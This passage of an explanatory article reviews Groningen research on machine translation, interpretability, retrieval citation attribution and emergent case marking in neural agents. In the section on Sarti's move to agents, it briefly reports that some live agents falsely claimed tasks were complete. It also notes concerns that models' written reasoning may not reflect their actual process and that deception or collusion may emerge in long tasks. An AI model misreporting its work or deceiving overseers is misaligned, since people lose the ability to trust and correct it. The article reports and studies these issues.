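The human score is low because editors often disagreed about what needed changing. One person's labels were not enough to rank the better measures reliably, so the team recommends using several annotators.

### Steering translation style

The thesis also covers ways to control how a model translates. Sarti and other colleagues had earlier developed RAMP, which controls formality and grammatical gender by choosing suitable examples for the prompt. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), Scalena, Sarti and colleagues instead intervened inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry in the list tends to correspond to one recognisable property of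 the text.

The researchers took novels in seven languages, each with two professional English translations. They used 20 examples of one translator's work to identify the entries that best distinguished it from machine translation or from the other translator's work. They then steered the model by raising or lowering those entries as it translated. A classifier estimated the probability that the result came from the intended translator. For the smallest of three models, the average probability was 0.10 with an ordinary prompt, 0.24 with the 20 examples in the prompt and 0.27 with steering. Steering was only slightly ahead on the two larger models, and on one of them, Llama 3.1, two simpler ways of intervening scored higher. Steering reduced translation quality when it was strong but not when it was moderate.

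The main advantage is that the model no longer has to process 20 examples with every request. Readers might not notice the style, though. Two people who tried to tell human from machine translations of *Pinocchio* were right only about 60% of the time.

### From translation to AI agents

In April 2026 Sarti won the European Association for Machine Translation's award for the best thesis of 2025. According to EAMT (2026), the four candidates were judged on the difficulty of the topic, the relevance of the results and the strength of the publications. Stap's Amsterdam thesis was highly commended.

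By then Sarti had moved to Boston. Northeastern University's page *Gabriele Sarti* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in David Bau's lab, working on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded computing network for studying why AI models make their predictions. Sarti told the lab in March 2026 that tests of model behaviour cover a lot of data but don't explain the results, while interpretability experiments can explain them but are hard to run on the same scale. He wants to build tools that connect the two.

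Sarti's reasons for studying interpretability have also shifted towards safety. In a statement titled *Gabriele Sarti* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he calls safety work urgent because AI agents now carry out long tasks with tools that affect the digital world. He argues that the reasoning that models write out often differs from the process that produces their answers, and that deception or collusion may appear only in long tasks. He proposes combining attribution methods that need little computation with counterfactual tests, which would show how far an agent's actions depend on its internal knowledge, the documents it retrieves and its external memory.

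The methods in his thesis would need a lot of work first. Inseq's full table requires a separate calculation for every word the model generates. PECoRe avoids most of these calculations by first selecting a few words, but Sarti said in the March talk that its original attribution method works only on short contexts. In long contexts, the scores spread over too many words. Newer methods handle long contexts better, but an audience member pointed out that calculating gradients over thousands of documents can exceed a lab's computing resources.

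Sarti's 2026 papers on agents take other approaches to the problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks provoking failures in live agents, some of which reported tasks as complete when they weren't. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small grid. They trained probes, simple networks meant to extract specific information from a model's activations, and recovered a rough map of the agent's position and goal. The agent also picked up a key that served no purpose in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards that key.

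Attribution over long reasoning was still unfinished in March. In one early experiment, Sarti and his collaborators used it to select the words in a model's written reasoning that mattered most to its answer. The model usually reached the same answer from those words and their activations alone. But as Sarti acknowledged, the selected words often included the answer or a sum that revealed it.

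## What did Edman, Qi, Lian and Padovani study, and what did they find?

Lukas Edman and Jirui Qi worked with Sarti and used his interpretability tools. Edman used them to study translation from very little data, and Qi used them to trace the sources of a model's answers. Yuchen Lian and Francesca Padovani work closer to linguistics and study how learners acquire a language and why languages change.

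### Edman: bytes or word pieces?

In his thesis, Edman concludes that two techniques can be very useful for languages with little data. One transfers what a model has learned from better-resourced languages, and the other builds the model on individual characters instead of words.

Most translation models split text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The pieces themselves don't show that German *Gesundheit* and Dutch *gezondheid* ("health") are spelled almost the same. A model that processes text one character at a time can use this similarity, but its input sequences are much longer.

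Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, compared mT5, the word-piece model that Cohere later used for Aya, with its counterpart ByT5, which reads bytes. Bytes are small units of computer storage, and an unaccented Latin letter takes up one while a Cyrillic letter takes up two. The two models were trained similarly and had similar numbers of parameters, up to 1.2 billion. The team trained them further on translation in six directions, mostly on 400 to 250,000 sentence pairs, producing 162 models.

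The table gives the largest versions' results for German-to-English translation. The first two columns of scores use chrF++, a 100-point measure of how many characters and words match a human translation. For the last two columns, the team replaced the names in the German sentences with random letters and counted how many the model copied correctly.

| Training pairs | mT5, chrF++ | ByT5, chrF++ | mT5, names copied | ByT5, names copied |
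|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 41 | 51 | 25% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 51 | 54 | 57% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 55 | 56 | 69% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 56 | 57 | 61% | 89% |
| 250,000 | 58 | 59 | 71% | 92% |

ByT5's lead shrank from ten points to one as the training data grew. ByT5 could copy unfamiliar strings almost from the start, while mT5 had to learn to. This probably explains part of the early lead. ByT5 was also better with rare words. A second measure, COMET, showed no significant difference between the models on larger German-English training sets. COMET processes text as word pieces, so the team doubted that it could evaluate a byte model fairly.

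The team also tested the German-English models on sentences in about 200 other languages, with no further training. ByT5 usually did better on languages in its original training data and on close relatives written in the same script. mT5 usually did better on the rest, many of them from West and Central Africa. This rule predicted the better model for 89% of the languages. But where mT5 did better, both models mostly translated so badly that the difference hardly matters.

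Too much training on German also made ByT5 worse at other languages. Its average score on them fell from 37.7 to 23.4, while mT5's fell only from 36.2 to 34.4. Freezing the first quarter of the layers that process the source sentence brought ByT5's average back up to 37.2 and lowered its German score by less than a point.

Processing text as bytes makes ByT5 slower than mT5. On the same hardware, the largest ByT5 translated 1.17 sentences a second, while mT5 translated 6.23. ByT5 also took four to five times as long to train. Edman and colleagues recommend ByT5 where data are scarce or time doesn't matter.

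They used Inseq to study how ByT5, a model that writes one byte at a time, translates words. For each byte, they measured how much the source sentence and the translation so far contributed. The source mattered most at the start of a word, then its influence fell quickly and the letters already written mattered more. This suggests that ByT5 uses the source to choose a word and then mostly spells it out. The pattern became sharper with more training data. Words with similar spellings in both languages were an exception. The source remained important throughout these words, as expected if the model is copying them, and the experiment with random names supports this explanation.

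In *My CV*, Edman lists a postdoctoral post with Alexander Fraser, at LMU Munich in 2024 and at TU Munich from 2025. He has continued to work on the subject there, and his papers include two benchmarks, CUTE and EXECUTE, that test how well language models understand the pieces their text is divided into. The CV also records that in 2021 he and Üstün entered a translation competition with Toral and van Noord, and took first place for translating Lower Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, into German.

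### Qi: which documents did the model use?

In retrieval-augmented generation, users can check an answer more easily if it cites the retrieved documents. The simplest method is to ask the model for citations, but it generates them like the rest of its answer, so they may not match the documents that influenced it. The model may also omit citations. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) asked two open models to cite their sources, and the models left more than half of their sentences without a citation.

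Qi and Sarti, the joint first authors, adapted PECoRe to the problem and called the result MIRAGE. It works on an answer the model has already written.

1. MIRAGE selects the words of the answer that depend on the documents, using PECoRe's comparison of probabilities with and without context. The threshold is one standard deviation above the answer's average.
2. For each selected word y, it finds the word y′ that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then restores the documents and scores each word j in them by ‖∇ⱼ[p(y) − p(y′)]‖, the sensitivity of the gap between the two probabilities to that word.
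3. It keeps the highest-scoring document words, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence receives all the citations of its selected words.

In one test, the model Zephyr generated an explanation that libraries "desensitize" a book at checkout so that it won't set off the alarm. The explanation came from the first of five documents. Zephyr's answer included no citations, but MIRAGE traced several of its words to that document.

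The table compares the two methods on long answers to everyday questions. Precision falls when a method cites irrelevant documents, and recall falls when it doesn't cite enough to support a statement.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Model cites its own sources | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | Model cites its own sources | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
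| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE was clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2, it found more of the right documents but also cited more wrong ones, so the overall gain was small. The test checked citations with another language model, TRUE, which decides whether one text follows from another and can make mistakes. In a second alarm example, Zephyr wrote that entering a code prevents false alarms, while the document said only that the code stops the siren. TRUE accepted the document as support, but MIRAGE did not cite it.

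Qi and colleagues treat this as a success for MIRAGE. But MIRAGE's citations, like Inseq's scores, show which text influenced the model's output, not whether the model used that text correctly. MIRAGE would be working as designed if it cited a document that the model had misread, so a reader still has to check the source.

The evidence from human judges is stronger, though it covers only short answers. On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with people's judgements 83.4% of the time without any labelled examples, and 86.7% after the team used 142 of them to set its threshold. TRUE reached 84.2% when the team first translated everything into English, but only 68.0% without translation. MIRAGE needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial systems. The team also tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters that had no special training in citing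 sources.

### Documents in other languages

A search in the user's own language often fails when that language has few texts. In one set of Khmer questions, 88% had an answer only in documents in other languages. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) tested whether models can use such documents. They gave four models, including Cohere's Aya Expanse, passages that contained the answer, so that a poor search could not affect the results. The three sets of questions covered 48 languages.

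On multiple-choice questions, the language of the passage made almost no difference. Aya Expanse scored 55.0% whether the passage was in the language of the question or in another language, and the other three models' scores changed by at most 1.4 points. When the models had to write out an answer, they did worse with foreign-language passages, partly because they often gave the right answer in the wrong language, despite instructions. Understanding the passage was therefore much less of a problem than writing in the user's language.

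The team checked this result with the first step of MIRAGE, which marked 95–100% of Aya Expanse's answers as dependent on the passage, whatever language the passage was in. This check adds little to the stronger evidence from the multiple-choice comparison, because MIRAGE's usual threshold is relative to the average within each answer, so most answers probably contain at least one word above it.

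Passages that lacked the answer did far more harm than passages in another language. On a set of open questions, Aya Expanse scored 41.4% with no passage and 71.1% with one useful passage in another language. Adding three passages on the same topic that lacked the answer lowered the score to about 47%, and their language hardly mattered. Three useful passages in other languages raised the score to 77.7%, higher than the 73.6% with a single useful passage in the user's language. Multilingual search is therefore useful if it ranks its results well.

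### Reasoning in the user's language

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but users can inspect it only if they can read it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages, and told them which language to reason in. The models often did not follow the instruction. When told to reason in French about competition mathematics, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters almost always reasoned in English.

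The researchers then began the model's reasoning for it with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would think in that language. The table shows the effect on the same DeepSeek model.

| Questions | Working in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
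| School mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The opening sentence nearly always worked, but it made the answers to hard questions worse. In competition mathematics, the two largest models gave about a third fewer correct answers, and the number fell by about half for the four smaller ones.

Training had a similar effect. The team trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The Thai and Telugu copies then reasoned in the requested language nearly every time, and the Japanese copy did so about 80% of the time. Accuracy fell on every set of questions, and increasing the examples to 250 recovered little of the loss. A hundred examples seem enough to change the language a model writes in, but not to teach it to reason well in that language.

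The study used machine translation for the training examples and most of the questions, which may have exaggerated the loss. The researchers also assumed that readable reasoning helps users, but did not test this. As Sarti has argued about AI agents, a model's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer, and in that case translating it would give users a false sense of oversight.

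### Lian: why do languages mark case?

English shows who does what to whom by word order, so "Tom chases Jerry" and "Jerry chases Tom" mean different things. Russian, Tamil and Turkish mark these roles on the noun and can order their words more freely. In *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (2021), Bisazza, Üstün and Stephan Sportel asked whether this makes a language harder to translate. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef cite it in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (2023) among the studies showing that recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, can learn free-order languages as well as fixed-order ones, as long as case marking is always present.

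Lian wanted to know why languages with free word order usually have rich case marking, while those with fixed order usually have little. Earlier simulations with neural networks, including one of her own, had failed to reproduce this trade-off.

Her simulation, NeLLCom, has two networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker receives a meaning, such as CHASE, TOM, JERRY, which consists of an action, the character who does it and the character it is done to. The speaker has to express this meaning in an invented language, and the listener has to recover it. With 10 characters and 8 actions, 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 meanings are possible, and Lian and colleagues set aside a third of them for testing.

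They invented two languages that both put the verb last and attach a marker, *mk*, to two-thirds of objects. In the fixed-order language, the subject always comes first, so the marker is redundant. In the flexible language, the subject comes first only half the time, so "Tom Jerry chase" could mean that either one is chasing the other, while "Tom Jerry mk chase" means that Tom is chasing Jerry.

In the first phase, each network learns its language from examples. In the second, the speaker produces its own sentences, and both networks receive a reward that depends on how well the listener understands:

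r = log p(action) + log p(actor) + log p(acted upon)

Each p is the probability that the listener gives to the correct item. The reward reaches its maximum, zero, when every p is 1. If the listener identifies the action with certainty but can't tell who is chasing whom, it gives each correct role a probability of 0.5, and the reward is log 1 + log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39. Training makes sentences with higher rewards more likely. The speaker may depart from the language it learned, and the reward doesn't directly favor shorter sentences.

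After the first phase, the speakers used word orders and markers in about the same proportions as in their examples. Communication then changed both languages. Speakers of the fixed-order language steadily dropped the redundant marker, and 17 of 20 pairs ended up with shorter sentences. In the flexible language, marking fell only to about 55%, while object-first order became twice as common as subject-first. Listeners understood 38.7% of new meanings before communication and 61.5% at their peak during it. Later in training, communication broke down in most pairs, which the team attributes to a known instability in the training method.

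The pairs that spoke the flexible language found different solutions. One settled on a single word order and still marked every object, so its sentences were clear but averaged 3.91 words. Another dropped most markers without settling on an order, so its sentences averaged only 3.19 words but were highly ambiguous. Across the pairs, shorter sentences were generally more ambiguous.

### How human were the results?

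Lian modelled the simulation on a 2017 experiment in which Maryia Fedzechkina and colleagues taught similar languages to two groups of 20 people over three days. Like the networks, people dropped markers more readily when the word order was fixed. They also tended to mark objects more in one order than in the other, as most of Lian's pairs of networks did. With the flexible language, most people kept both orders and used the marker more systematically, whereas most of the networks came to favour one order. Several people found a way to be both brief and clear, but only one pair of networks did.

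A larger difference is that the people changed the language just by learning it, without a partner to talk to, while the networks changed it only when they communicated. Lian's training method makes the networks' result almost inevitable, because its first phase rewards a network for matching the proportions in its examples. The simulation therefore shows that pressure to be understood is enough to produce the trade-off without a built-in preference for brevity, but it can't show that people need the same pressure.

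The speakers and listeners in NeLLCom could not change roles. In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) let each agent both speak and listen, and let agents talk in groups. The trade-off appeared again, in both individuals and whole groups. Larger groups developed less redundant languages, and pairs that had learned different languages quickly adapted to each other.

*Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) is about languages that mark only some objects. Spanish has *Pepe ve la película* ("Pepe sees the film") but *Pepe ve a la actriz* ("Pepe sees the actress"), with an extra *a* because the object is human. People are more often subjects than objects, so the marker may keep listeners from mistaking a human object for the subject. Experiments with people have given conflicting results about the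 cause. One study found that such marking arises as people learn a language, while a later one with over 300 participants found that it arises only when they communicate.

In Lian's main version, ten characters could be subjects or objects and ten could only be objects. The agents had no concept of a living thing and could learn only how often each character played each role. Learning alone again produced no selective marking. After communication, the agents used fewer markers overall but kept significantly more of them for objects that could also have been subjects. The difference was small in the language closest to the human experiments. People in the larger study had added markers when they communicated, while the agents relied more on word order.

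Lian and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that communication is the cause. The support is limited because their training method again made change through learning alone unlikely. Their more original finding is that selective marking can arise from the statistics of who does what, without any concept of what is alive. Lian's work since her defence in December 2025 is undocumented.

### Padovani: speech to children as training data

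Padovani works with real speech instead of invented languages. In 2025 Padovani and colleagues reported that training language models on the short, simple sentences adults tend to use with young children does not consistently improve how well the models learn grammar in English, French or German. The post that Groningen advertised on Bisazza's Vidi project aimed to use child language to help low-resource languages, which have little training data, and this result is a setback for the simplest way of doing that. The speech may still help children, who can also see what adults are talking about and get a response when they speak.
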